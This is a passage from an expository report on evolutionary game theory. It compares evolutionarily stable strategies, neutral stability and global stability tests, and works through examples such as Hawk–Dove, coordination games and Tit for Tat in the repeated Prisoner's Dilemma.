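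The opposite rule, in which the first to arrive leaves and the second stays, works equally well. When animals following different rules meet, they either both give way or both wait, which harms them greatly. Animals following the rarer rule therefore do worse, and the rule that becomes established first persists. Maynard Smith had allowed for such cases when he defined the ESS, writing that "the stability need not be global." A game may have several ESSs, and a population's initial composition determines which one it reaches.

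## The case for the ESS: every rare mutant must lose

Maynard Smith's definition requires a strategy to beat mutants only while they are rare, and its defenders think this is enough. A new behaviour starts with one animal or a handful. If it does worse than the resident strategy while it is rare, it dies out, so how well it would do once common doesn't matter. A test that also covered common mutants would reject some strategies because of situations that never arise.

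This reasoning suits single mutants and people who experiment one at a time. It is less convincing for a flock blown onto an island where another flock already lives, because the newcomers may make up a third of the population on the first day.

Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in a handbook chapter also called *Evolutionary Game Theory*, turn the argument into a small model. Residents play x, a share ε of the population plays a mutant strategy m, and offspring copy their parent. The mutants' share then grows at the rate

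ε(1 − ε) × (what a mutant earns − what a resident earns),

so rare mutants dwindle if they earn less than residents. With only these two types present, the exact rate doesn't matter. The conclusion holds for any process in which the better-paid type gains ground.

Maynard Smith and Price counted a tie against the resident because a tied mutant can spread by chance. Most such mutants disappear, but in the standard models of population genetics, a single neutral mutant in a population of n has a one in n chance of eventually replacing everyone else. Since new mutants keep arriving, the resident strategy can vanish without ever doing worse than a mutant. Long before that, drift can also allow other strategies to invade, as when Mice accumulate among Retaliators.

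A strict tie-break guards against this, but only weakly while the mutants are rare. Pure Hawks that enter a half-Hawk population earn as much as the residents do against residents, and less only against other pure Hawks. When their share is ε, their average payoff is ε/2 below the residents', which is 0.05 when they are a tenth of the population and 0.005 when they are a hundredth. Very rare Hawks therefore drift almost like neutral mutants, but selection against them strengthens as their share rises.

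### Why the three forms agree

The ESS has three versions: the two-part test, a positive invasion barrier against each mutant, and superiority throughout a neighbourhood. To see why they pick out the same strategies, let g be the resident's lead over the mutant in meetings with residents, and let h be its lead in meetings with mutants:

g = x·Ax − m·Ax and h = x·Am − m·Am.

When mutants make up a share ε, a player meets a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. The resident's overall lead is therefore

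(1 − ε)g + εh.

As ε rises from 0 to 1, this lead moves in a straight line from g to h.

The two-part test follows from the left-hand end of the line. If g is positive, the lead is positive for all small enough ε, whatever h is. If g is negative, rare mutants do better than residents. If g is zero, the lead is εh, which is positive only if h is. So x has a positive barrier against m exactly when g > 0, or when g = 0 and h > 0.

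The line also gives the height of the barrier. If h is zero or positive, the mutant does worse at every share below 1, and the barrier is 1. If h is negative, the lead falls to zero at

ε = g/(g − h).

The barrier is high when deviating costs a lot among residents and mutants gain little from each other's company.

If x beats the population average everywhere in some neighbourhood of x, then every mutant m faces a positive barrier. To see this, let w = (1 − ε)x + εm be the mixed population. When ε is small enough, w lies inside that neighbourhood, so x beats the average. As shown earlier, x's lead over the average is ε times its lead over m, so x also beats m.

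The opposite direction takes more work. We follow the straight line from x through a nearby population y until some pure strategy that x uses drops to probability zero, and we call that end point m. The population y is then a mixture of x and a small share ε of m, so x earns more than the average in y if ε is below the barrier against m. Because m omits a strategy that x uses, it is at least a certain distance from x, so ε shrinks as y approaches x. The argument therefore works for every y near x, provided the barriers against the various end points do not shrink towards zero.

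Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund introduced the neighbourhood form in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1979) because it leads to a short proof that a population near an ESS returns to it. They derive this form from the barrier form in one line of algebra and leave the proviso implicit.

### One barrier for all mutants

If x is an ESS, it has a smallest barrier, and that barrier is positive. Suppose instead that the barriers g/(g − h) tend to zero along a sequence of end points m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. Payoffs in a finite game are bounded, so g must tend to zero while h stays negative. Each mutant is a list of finitely many probabilities, so a subsequence converges to a limit, m*. Like the end points, m* omits a pure strategy that x uses, so it differs from x. Against m*, g is zero and h is zero or negative, so x fails the tie-break and is not an ESS.

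The end points are the most dangerous mutants, because a mutant halfway between x and an end point changes the population half as much as the end point does and so needs twice the share to have the same effect. The smallest barrier among the end points therefore holds against every mutant. Game theorists call it a uniform invasion barrier.

Weibull points out that the argument from rarity depends on this result. If the barriers had no positive lower limit, no finite population would be large enough to keep out every mutant.

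An ESS can fail against two different mutants at once, as the earlier example of Hawks and Doves entering together showed. More generally, *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) proves that only a pure strategy can resist every combination of rare mutants.

A mixed strategy earns the average of what its component pure strategies earn, so in any population at least one of them does as well as the mixture. If all the component strategies enter together as mutants, at least one is not at a disadvantage.

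### Where the proof breaks

The proof uses two facts: the resident's lead changes in a straight line as mutants spread, and a mutant is a list of finitely many probabilities. The first fails when more than two animals meet at once. Milchtaich (2017), in *Static Stability in Games*, constructs a four-player game with three pure strategies in which playing the first is an ESS without a uniform barrier. Take a mutant that plays the second strategy with probability s and the third otherwise. Residents do better than these mutants when

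(2s − ε)² > 2s².

The mutants therefore win when their share lies between about 0.59s and 3.41s. That is between 5.9 and 34 per cent of the population when s is 0.1, and between 0.59 and 3.4 per cent when s is 0.01. Every mutant faces a positive barrier, but the barriers get arbitrarily close to zero as s shrinks. At s = 0 the range disappears, and the mutant loses at every share. With pairwise meetings the barriers cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, because the limit of a sequence of mutants with barriers shrinking to zero would itself be a mutant that the resident fails to beat.

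A theorem that Vincent Crawford published in 1990, and that a standard handbook repeated, implied that every ESS in a multi-player game of this kind has a uniform barrier. Milchtaich's example refutes it. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, explain that the neighbourhood form and the uniform barrier are still equivalent with any number of players. Both are therefore stronger than the two-part test in multi-player games. For games with more general nonlinear payoffs, *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* defines an ESS by the neighbourhood form.

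With infinitely many pure strategies, the neighbourhood form can fail even when the barriers are high. In another of Milchtaich's games, each player picks a number from an interval around zero, and picking x against y earns −2x² + 3xy. If everyone picks 0, a lone deviant to x loses 2x², so 0 passes the two-part test. The barrier against every mutant is 2/3. Yet if the whole population moves to 0.1, its members earn 0.01 each and a player who stays at 0 earns nothing. In a finite game, every state near the candidate strategy is equivalent to a population with a few deviants. Here, a nearby state can also be one in which everyone has deviated slightly, and the barriers only protect against rare mutants.

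An ESS can have a uniform barrier even when the strategy set is infinite. *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert-Wilkens-Lewenstein quantum game* proves directly that the game's ESS has a uniform barrier of at least (sin γ)/2, where γ measures the entanglement between the players' moves. This lower bound approaches zero as γ does.

### Two conventions

In the simplest coordination game, two players earn 2 each if they both choose the first strategy, 1 each if they both choose the second, and nothing if they differ.

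| Payoff to the row player | against first | against second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |

Each pure strategy is the only best reply to itself, so both are ESSs. Their barriers differ.

| Resident | Mutant | g | h | Barrier g/(g − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 2 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Second | First | 1 | −2 | 1/3 |

These are also the uniform barriers, since a mutant that only sometimes plays the other strategy is easier to resist. For instance, if the residents play the second strategy, a mutant that plays each strategy half the time needs a population share of 2/3, rather than 1/3, to match the residents' payoff.

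The game has a third symmetric equilibrium, in which players choose the first strategy with probability 1/3. Residents earn 2/3 on average against each other, and a mutant that always plays the first strategy also earns 2/3 against them. But the mutant earns 2 against another such mutant, while a resident earns only 2/3 against one, so the mixture fails the tie-break and has no invasion barrier.

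The convention with the higher barrier can give everyone a lower payoff. Adding a constant to a column of the table changes neither g nor h, because it raises the resident's and the mutant's payoffs equally. Adding 1 to the first column and 4 to the second gives a game that Milchtaich uses, with rows (3, 4) and (1, 5). The barriers are still 2/3 and 1/3, but everyone now earns 3 under the first convention and 5 under the second. Game theorists call the first convention risk dominant, which in a game with two strict conventions means that its barrier is above one half.

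### How many ESSs a game can have

The support of a strategy is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. By the Bishop–Cannings theorem, the support of one ESS cannot contain the support of another. Weibull credits the underlying observation to Haigh in 1975 and gives a slightly stronger form, in which the support of an ESS cannot contain the support of any other symmetric equilibrium strategy.

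Every pure strategy that an ESS x uses must earn the same against x, because otherwise x could do better by dropping the worse ones. So any other strategy y that uses only those pure strategies ties with x against x. Since x is an ESS, it must then earn more against y than y does. So y is not a best reply to itself, and therefore not an equilibrium strategy.

A game with n pure strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, and each can belong to at most one ESS, so the number of ESSs is finite. The support of one ESS also cannot contain the support of another, which lowers the limit to three ESSs in a game with three pure strategies and ten in a game with five. An interior ESS is the only ESS in its game, because its support contains every other support.

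The theorem saves a good deal of checking. Since both pure strategies in the coordination game are ESSs, no mixture of them can be.

The tie-break also excludes every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. If such a strategy is a best reply to itself, the alternative does equally well against residents and at least as well against mutants. The Nash condition alone does not exclude all of these strategies.

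### Games with no ESS, and games with several

Critics object that many games have no ESS. Haigh's three-strategy game and rock–paper–scissors are two examples. This rarely happens in games with only two pure strategies. Let d₁ be the first strategy's payoff advantage over the second when the opponent plays the first, and d₂ the second strategy's advantage over the first when the opponent plays the second. Weibull classifies the games in which neither d₁ nor d₂ is zero by the signs of these two numbers.

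| Signs of d₁ and d₂ | Typical game | ESSs |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Prisoner's Dilemma | the strategy that always does better |
| Both positive | Coordination | both pure strategies |
| Both negative | Hawk–Dove | one mixture, with share d₂/(d₁ + d₂) of the first |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so defection is the only ESS. Both players would still do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

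For larger games, a defender can answer that the absence of an ESS is informative, because it means that payoffs alone do not protect any single strategy against all rare mutants. A biologist therefore has no reason, from this test, to expect one strategy to persist. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not follow that the population will never settle. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund give examples of populations that settle at a mixture that is not an ESS.

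The opposite complaint is that when a game has several ESSs, the outcome depends on history. In the coordination game, a convention that gives everyone a payoff of 1 passes the test even though another would give everyone 2. A defender of the ESS can reasonably reply that such outcomes do depend on history. Once a population has settled on the worse convention, a lone reformer gains nothing by switching, and the barrier of 1/3 means that reformers would have to make up more than a third of the population to do better than the rest.

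The barrier also depends on whether players can communicate. Weibull describes an extension in which players exchange signals that don't directly affect payoffs before they choose. Suppose the residents all send the same signal and play the second strategy whatever signal they receive. A mutant sends a different signal and plays the first strategy only if it receives that signal back. It earns 1 against residents, as they do against each other. Two mutants recognise each other and earn 2 each, while a resident still earns 1 against a mutant. The tie-break now favours the mutant, and the barrier falls from 1/3 to zero. This "secret handshake" needs a signal that the residents don't use. If they already send every signal at random and ignore what they receive, a mutant can't identify other mutants.

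### Contests with roles

A more serious objection concerns contests in which the players can tell their roles apart, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder. A strategy then gives an instruction for each role, and each animal is equally likely to be in either. Selten (1978) showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (published in a journal in 1980) that a mixed strategy can never be an ESS in such a contest. An ESS must be a strict equilibrium, in which any change of behaviour in either role lowers the player's payoff.

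To see why, suppose that owners have an alternative that earns exactly as much against resident intruders as the resident behaviour does. A mutant could adopt this alternative as an owner but behave like a resident as an intruder. When two mutants meet, one is the owner and the other the intruder, so a mutant owner always faces an intruder that behaves like a resident, and it earns as much as a resident owner would. As intruders, mutants and residents behave identically, so they also earn the same. The resident therefore has no advantage in the tie-break and is not an ESS. A mixed strategy always allows such an alternative, because each pure strategy in the mixture does as well as the mixture itself. Geritz (2011) gives a similar proof in lecture notes, and welcomes the result because it spares theorists the often difficult task of checking whether a mixture is stable.

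Half Hawk passed all four tests when the animals could not tell their roles apart, but it has no barrier once they can. Suppose the residents play Hawk half the time in both roles, and a mutant plays Hawk as an owner and Dove as an intruder. Every strategy earns ½ against half Hawk, so the mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other. When two mutants meet, the owner takes the prize of 2 without a fight, and each earns 1 on average. A resident facing a mutant earns 1.5 as an owner and −0.5 as an intruder, or ½ on average, so the mutant has the higher overall payoff however rare it is.

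The mutant's rule is itself an ESS, because an owner that switched to Dove would get 1 instead of 2, and an intruder that switched to Hawk would get −1 instead of 0. As in the waiting contests, the reverse rule is also an ESS, and each rule resists invasion by the other as long as the other's share of the population is below one half.

Whether this counts against the ESS depends on the contest. In Hawk–Dove, the strict equilibria make the definite prediction that a visible difference will settle the dispute. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* extends this to all contests in which the roles do not affect the payoffs. The stable outcomes of these contests are exactly the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal suggests an action to each player, and each does best to follow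 the suggestion if the other does. In an animal contest, the difference between the roles serves as the signal.

But some games with roles have no strict equilibrium. If one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, one of them always wants to change, so there is no ESS. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of adapting the definition. One requires the resident to beat the mutant in both roles, and another requires it to earn more in total over the two roles. Both allow only pure strategies. A weaker version, from Ross Cressman, requires the resident to do better in at least one role, and it can allow mixed strategies.

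A good reason for the weaker version is that some mixed states in games with roles are stable under the replicator dynamic, and a definition that excludes every mixture misses them. However, the weaker version lets a mutant do better than the resident in one role, as long as it does worse in the other. Pairwise contests without roles don't require a choice between the two versions, because a mutant has only one average payoff to compare with the resident's.

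## The case for neutral stability: a tie is not a defeat

In a contest with several moves, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise, including many that never do. Mouse and Retaliator, for example, differ only in how they answer an attack. Neither attacks first, so they earn the same payoff against each other as against themselves, and this tie prevents either from being an ESS. Defenders of neutral stability think the ESS test is too strict, because natural selection does not favour a mutant that only matches the resident's payoff.

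In *Evolutionary dynamics and a refinement of the neutral stability criterion*, Torstensson (2005) traces neutral stability to Maynard Smith's 1982 book and presents it as a way to deal with equally successful mutants, since many games have no ESS.

If a mutant ties with the resident in both parts of the two-part test, the two earn the same whatever their shares of the population, and their numbers change only by chance, which biologists call drift. The weak test allows drift but still rules out any rare mutant that would spread by earning more. Avramopoulos compares an ESS to a strict local maximum, which is higher than every point around it, and an NSS to a local maximum that may have equally high points beside it.

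### Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet again after each round with probability δ, and each can base its next move on the earlier rounds. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With δ = 0.75, a pair plays four rounds on average.

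Multiplying the total payoff by 1 − δ puts it on the scale of a single round. The first round then has a weight of 1/4, and all later rounds together have 3/4. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its opponent's previous move. Against it, Always Defect therefore gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a payoff of 4/4 + 3/4 = 1.75.

| Payoff to the row player | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
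|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate earn 3 against themselves and each other, so Tit for Tat is not an ESS. It is an NSS, even if mutants can use any strategy. A player who defects while Tit for Tat is cooperating gains 1, but then faces a defection and gets at most 1 in the next round instead of 3. Since the next round happens with probability 0.75, the expected loss is at least 1.5. So only mutants that always cooperate with Tit for Tat can tie with it, and Tit for Tat earns 3 against them. They can't average more than 3 among themselves, because two players never earn more than 6 in total in a round.

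Always Defect is also an NSS. A mutant that ties with it must defect for as long as its opponent does, so two such mutants never start cooperating. Neutral stability therefore does not determine whether a population will cooperate. The repeated game has infinitely many NSSs but no ESS.

For the three strategies in the table, one can work out how far Tit for Tat's protection extends. If a share t of the population plays Tit for Tat and a share d plays Always Defect, Tit for Tat's lead over the population average is

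d(1.5t − 0.25).

The lead is zero when there are no defectors, and when there are some it is positive as long as Tit for Tat makes up more than a sixth of the population.

### Messages that cost nothing

Ties are also unavoidable when players can exchange free messages before they act. Take the earlier coordination game, in which the first convention pays 2 and the second pays 1. Suppose that players can first send signal a or b, and that everyone sends a and plays the first strategy whatever signal they receive. A mutant that would respond to b by playing the second strategy behaves like a resident, because nobody sends b. So this convention is not an ESS, although it gives everyone the highest payoff in the game. It is an NSS, because if a mutant earns 2 against residents, residents also earn 2 against it, and it can't earn more than 2 against its own kind.

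The weak test does exclude some conventions. If everyone sends a and plays the second strategy, mutants can use b as a secret handshake, so that convention is not even neutrally stable. In repeated games where each player sees only a private, imperfect signal of what the other did, an equilibrium is called belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the player believes about what the other has seen. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows that neutral stability also excludes all of these equilibria, leaving aside games with exceptional payoffs.

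Ties are unavoidable in some models, so these models have to use the weaker test, neutral stability. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), some mutants always do exactly as well as the incumbents, so no population can be evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

### Boyd and Lorberbaum's result

Early writers on the repeated game overlooked the ties. Tit for Tat had won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) and Maynard Smith (1982) published proofs that it was evolutionarily stable, but Sigmund points out that these proofs showed only that it is a Nash equilibrium strategy.

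Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the problem affects every pure strategy. Their standard differs from Maynard Smith's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, a mutant may tie with the resident, but the resident must then do at least as well as that mutant against every third strategy. This standard is stricter than neutral stability. Even half Hawk, which is an ESS, would fail it, because Dove ties with half Hawk and does better against Hawk than half Hawk does.

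The third strategy matters because Boyd and Lorberbaum assume that several kinds of mutants can be present at once, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) explains. Their result also requires that another round be likely enough and that players make no mistakes.

Tit for Tat fails this standard when two mutants appear together. The first, Tit for Two Tats, defects only after two defections in a row, so it ties with Tit for Tat. The second, Suspicious Tit for Tat, defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Tit for Tat retaliates against it, and the two then take turns defecting, which gives Tit for Tat 1.71. Tit for Two Tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from then on and it earns 2.25. Tit for Two Tats therefore does better than Tit for Tat, however rare the two mutants are.

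A similar pair of mutants, an imitator and a tester, defeats any pure strategy E. The imitator acts like E unless its opponent's opening move differs from E's. If it does, the imitator plays the opposite of E's second move and then always defects. E-players and imitators all open with E's move, so the imitator ties with E. The tester opens with the other move and uses its opponent's second move to tell imitators from E. From the third round on, it always cooperates with an imitator and always defects against E. Against the tester, the imitator may earn 1 less than E in the second round, but it then earns 4 a round, while E earns at most 1. With these payoffs, the imitator earns more than E overall whenever the probability of another round is above one quarter.

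A defender of neutral stability can reply that the two mutants must keep arriving together. Suspicious Tit for Tat earns only 2.29 against Tit for Tat, which earns 3 against itself, so Suspicious Tit for Tat dies out unless new mutations keep reintroducing it. Even when it makes up 1 per cent of the population, Tit for Two Tats has an advantage of only 0.005 over Tit for Tat.

Another response is to break the ties. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be an ESS if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Mistakes can produce any sequence of moves, so any difference in how two strategies would respond eventually affects their payoffs. The resident strategy must then be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence. Always Defect meets this condition because its opponent cannot change its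 behaviour. Tit for Tat fails it because retaliating against a mistaken defection by another Tit for Tat player is not the best reply. If the player retaliates, the two take turns defecting and the retaliator averages 2.29 from then on, compared with 3 if it lets the mistake pass.

One can also break payoff ties in favour of the simpler strategy. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) treats strategies as machines and counts those with fewer internal states as simpler. Always Defect, which needs only one state, is then the sole ESS. Tit for Tat needs two, so it loses the tie with Always Cooperate, which needs one.

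These small additions to the model therefore decide which strategies pass the strict test. This is a good argument for using the weak test, at least when a biologist does not know which small effects are present. The weak test also picks out some strategies in a game where the strict test picks out none. Researchers spent about fifteen years proving that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS, which, according to *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, makes it hard to predict which strategies will persist.

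### Indirect invasion

Drift is a more serious problem for neutral stability, and it needs only one new mutant at a time. Always Cooperate can drift into a population of Tit for Tat players. If its share is c, a rare defector earns 1.75 + 2.25c, which exceeds the 3 that the others earn once c is above five ninths (56 per cent). Always Defect cannot invade Tit for Tat directly, but it can invade once enough players are Always Cooperate, a neutral mutant. Matthijs van Veelen calls this an indirect invasion.

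The defectors' success may be temporary. Under the replicator dynamic, Tit for Tat's share grows whenever defectors are present and that share is above one sixth. If Always Cooperate has drifted to, say, 70 per cent, defectors spread at first by exploiting it. But Tit for Tat also spreads, because it loses less to the defectors than Always Cooperate does. Eventually the defectors have too few players to exploit and die out. They take over permanently only if Always Cooperate has passed five sixths, or 83 per cent, before they arrive.

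A population of defectors can also be invaded indirectly. Suspicious Tit for Tat is a neutral mutant there, because it defects first and then copies its opponent's defections. Once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up 26 per cent of the population, a strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its opponent can invade. This third strategy earns 2.25 against Suspicious Tit for Tat and 0.56 against Always Defect, while the residents earn 1.

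García and van Veelen (2016, *In and out of equilibrium I*) proved that when another round is likely enough, every equilibrium of such a repeated game can be invaded indirectly in this way. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025, *Repeated games with partner choice*) explain why. Cooperation depends on a threat to punish defectors, but nobody carries out the threat while everyone cooperates. A mutant that cannot punish therefore does as well as the rest. If it takes over, defectors can exploit it.

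García and van Veelen tested the theory on simulated populations whose strategies could become arbitrarily complex. They counted a single strategy as established when it made up at least 90 per cent of the population, because most mutants disappear quickly. They checked whether an established strategy gave way to an indirect invasion, in which neutral mutants are followed by one with an advantage. Such invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. Cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

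Graser and colleagues let players leave their partners and find new ones. Tit for Tat is then no longer an equilibrium, because a mutant can defect against it once and move on. Many equilibria remain, but each is still open to indirect invasion. Defectors even become easier to displace. A mutant that defects and leaves is neutral among them, and if it takes over, another mutant can invade by defecting once and then cooperating with any partner that has stayed. In simulations with 100 players, averaged over a wide range of payoffs and continuation probabilities, the option to leave raised cooperation by 42 per cent.

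A mutant can also tie while behaving differently from the residents. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) studies people who decide whom to help by reputation. In one version of the model, a mutant that ignores reputations and helps at random, as often as the residents help on average, earns exactly what the residents earn, whatever its share of the population. No norm for assigning reputations can prevent this mutant from spreading by neutral drift.

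### Strategies that drift can't undermine

Some NSSs are safe from indirect invasion, and van Veelen's *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) proposes a test for them. A strategy y is a neutral mutant of x if y·Ax = x·Ax and x·Ay = y·Ay. It is an advantageous mutant of x if it earns more against x than x does, or if it earns the same against x but more against y than x does. An NSS is a strategy with no advantageous mutants. It is robust against indirect invasions if there is also no chain of neutral mutants leading from it to a strategy that has an advantageous mutant.

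Every ESS is robust because it has no neutral mutants. Tit for Tat is not robust, since Always Cooperate is a neutral mutant of Tit for Tat and Always Defect is an advantageous mutant of Always Cooperate.

The test distinguishes the two conventions in the game with messages. If everyone sends a or b at random and always plays the second strategy, the secret handshake fails and the convention is an NSS. But a mutant that sends only a is neutral, and if it takes over, a handshake using b works. The convention in which everyone plays the first strategy is robust because it already gives everyone the maximum payoff of 2, and so does every strategy that neutral drift can reach from it.

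Robust strategies come in groups called evolutionarily stable sets, or ES sets, which Bernhard Thomas introduced in 1985. In a convenient form of the definition, given later by Dieter Balkenborg and Karl Schlag, an ES set is a nonempty set of symmetric Nash equilibrium strategies that is closed, meaning it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. If any strategy y ties against a member x, so that y·Ax = x·Ax, then x·Ay ≥ y·Ay must hold, with strict inequality when y lies outside the set. Thomas compared each member only with strategies close to it, but van Veelen proved that both definitions give the same sets.

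Van Veelen's main result is that a strategy is robust exactly when it belongs to a minimal ES set, one that contains no smaller ES set. Narang and Shaiju extend the result to contests with roles in *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*. The proof is short for symmetric games with finitely many pure strategies.

Suppose x is robust, and let N be the set containing x and every strategy reachable from x through a chain of neutral mutants. No member z of N has an advantageous mutant, so z is a best reply to itself. If y earns the same payoff against z as z does, then z·Ay ≥ y·Ay. Equality would make y a neutral mutant of z, and so a member of N, so the inequality is strict for every such y outside N.

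N is also closed. If a sequence of members converges to a limit, infinitely many of them use the same pure strategies, because there are only finitely many possible supports. These pure strategies all earn the same against each of those members, and therefore also against the limit. The limit uses only these strategies, so it is a neutral mutant of those members and belongs to N. Hence N is an ES set.

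Conversely, suppose that x belongs to some ES set. Its neutral mutants must also belong to the set, because x would have to beat any outsider that tied against it. A chain of neutral mutants therefore never leaves the set, and no member of the set has an advantageous mutant, so x is robust. Neutrality is mutual, so an ES set that contains one member of N contains all of N, which makes N minimal.

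Drift can move a population around inside an ES set, but selection brings the population back if it is pushed slightly outside. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no robust strategy, so it has no ES set.

### Ascending and eroding strategies

Torstensson separates NSSs in another way, by how well they do against strategies that are absent at equilibrium. An NSS is ascending if it weakly dominates all its neutral mutants, never earning less than they do and sometimes earning more. An ESS also counts as ascending, since it has no neutral mutants. An NSS is eroding if one of its neutral mutants weakly dominates it. Torstensson gives this example:

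| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Strategies 1 and 2 and all mixtures of them are NSSs, and the game has no ESS. Strategy 1 is ascending because it does better against strategy 3. Strategy 2 and the mixtures are eroding.

All these NSSs are robust against indirect invasions, because strategy 3 earns nothing against any of them. By contrast, Tit for Tat is ascending but not robust in the table with Always Cooperate and Always Defect. Torstensson's classification also depends on which strategies the game includes. If players can also use Tit for Two Tats and Suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat is no longer ascending, because Tit for Two Tats ties with it and does better against Suspicious Tit for Tat.

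Torstensson expected repeated small disturbances to move a population from eroding strategies to ascending ones. To test this, he added migration to the replicator dynamic, with newcomers spread equally over the three strategies. With one migrant per million, the population settled at about 56 per cent strategy 1 and 44 per cent strategy 2, an eroding mixture. Migration replaces more players of strategy 1 than of strategy 2 because strategy 1 is more common, and this offsets strategy 1's small advantage. Rarer migration would not help, since strategy 3, which gives strategy 1 its advantage, would become rarer in proportion.

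A second model did support the refinement. In it, players switched to whichever strategy was doing best, but every strategy always kept a minimum share of players. Torstensson conceded that this minimum was hard to justify, but suggested that youth subcultures might be an example, since some people in them always prefer an uncommon style.

### What an NSS guarantees, and games without one

When a population plays an NSS, no single kind of mutant can spread from rarity by earning more. Under the replicator dynamic, a population that starts close enough to an NSS also stays close to it, though it may not return. The replicator dynamic assumes an infinitely large population, so this result does not cover drift. In a finite population, how long an NSS lasts depends on how far neutral mutants must spread before another mutant can exploit them, and on how often both kinds of mutant arise.

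Every game with two pure strategies has an NSS, because in the trivial cases without an ESS every strategy is neutrally stable. With three pure strategies there may be none, as in Haigh's game. Rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw also has none. Its only symmetric equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time, and every mutant earns the same against this mixture as the mixture earns against itself. Against a mutant that always plays rock, the mixture earns (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, while two such mutants draw and earn 0. The mixture does worse against the mutant than the mutant does against itself, so it is not an NSS. If the payoff for a loss were −1, the mixture would earn 0 against every mutant, as would any mutant against its own kind, and the mixture would be an NSS.

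## The case for global tests: any mutant, at any frequency

Global tests are needed because mutants are not always rare. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that an ESS resists invasion only until the mutants reach a critical share of the population. In Maynard Smith and Price's table, the mixture of Hawk and Bully resists Retaliators only until they make up 21 per cent of the population.

Mutants may arrive together, like the flock blown onto an occupied island. A disaster can also make a mutant type common without any newcomers. If a disease kills nine in ten residents but spares a mutant type that was 3 per cent of the population, that type's share rises to almost a quarter.

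Mutants may also be rare overall but common locally, if they live close together. Suppose Retaliators are 2 per cent of a population spread evenly over twenty valleys, but they all live in one valley and animals meet only their neighbours. Retaliators then make up 40 per cent of that valley's population, well above the barrier. The insects for which Hamilton proposed his "unbeatable" sex ratio are an extreme case, because when two mothers share a host, a single mutant mother is half of the players there.

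The argument from clusters has a limit. A global test compares players who face the same mix of opponents, so passing it does not protect a strategy against mutants who mostly meet each other. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defection does better against both strategies, so it passes every test in this report. Now suppose that one valley has 80 cooperators and 20 defectors and another has 100 defectors. In the first valley defectors earn more than cooperators, 4.4 against 3.2, as the global test implies. But most defectors live in the second valley and earn only 2, so defectors average 2.4 over both valleys, less than the cooperators do.

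### A barrier of 1

As a mutant m spreads, the resident x's payoff advantage over it changes linearly from g, the advantage in meetings with residents, to h, the advantage in meetings with mutants. The ESS test concerns this advantage when mutants are rare. The GESS test, x·Ay > y·Ay for every y other than x, concerns it when mutants make up nearly the whole population, and requires h > 0 for every mutant.

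If this holds for every mutant, x also earns more than the mutant at every lower frequency. When a share ε of the population plays m and the rest play x, the population's average strategy differs from x. A GESS x therefore earns more than the population average, and so more than m. This is true for every ε above zero, so a GESS has an invasion barrier of 1 against every mutant.

The converse is almost true, with one exception. Suppose the strategies are Lock, Key and Neither. A Lock and a Key earn 1 each when they meet, and every other meeting gives both players 0. Half Lock and half Key is an ESS with a barrier of 1 against every mutant. But when everyone else plays Neither, a lone player of this mixture earns 0, as they do, so the mixture is a GNSS but not a GESS. A GESS needs a barrier of 1 against every mutant and must also earn more than the mutants when only one player still uses it.

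A GESS can therefore invade other strategies as well as resist invasion. If everyone plays another strategy y, the first player to adopt the GESS x earns more than the rest. Avramopoulos uses this property to study why new Internet protocols so often fail to spread. Engineers call a technology incrementally deployable if its early adopters benefit, and a GESS is incrementally deployable whatever technology is already in use.

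### Equilibria under the global tests

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove three properties of these strategies for a wider class of games than the one considered here. The proofs are short for pairwise meetings.

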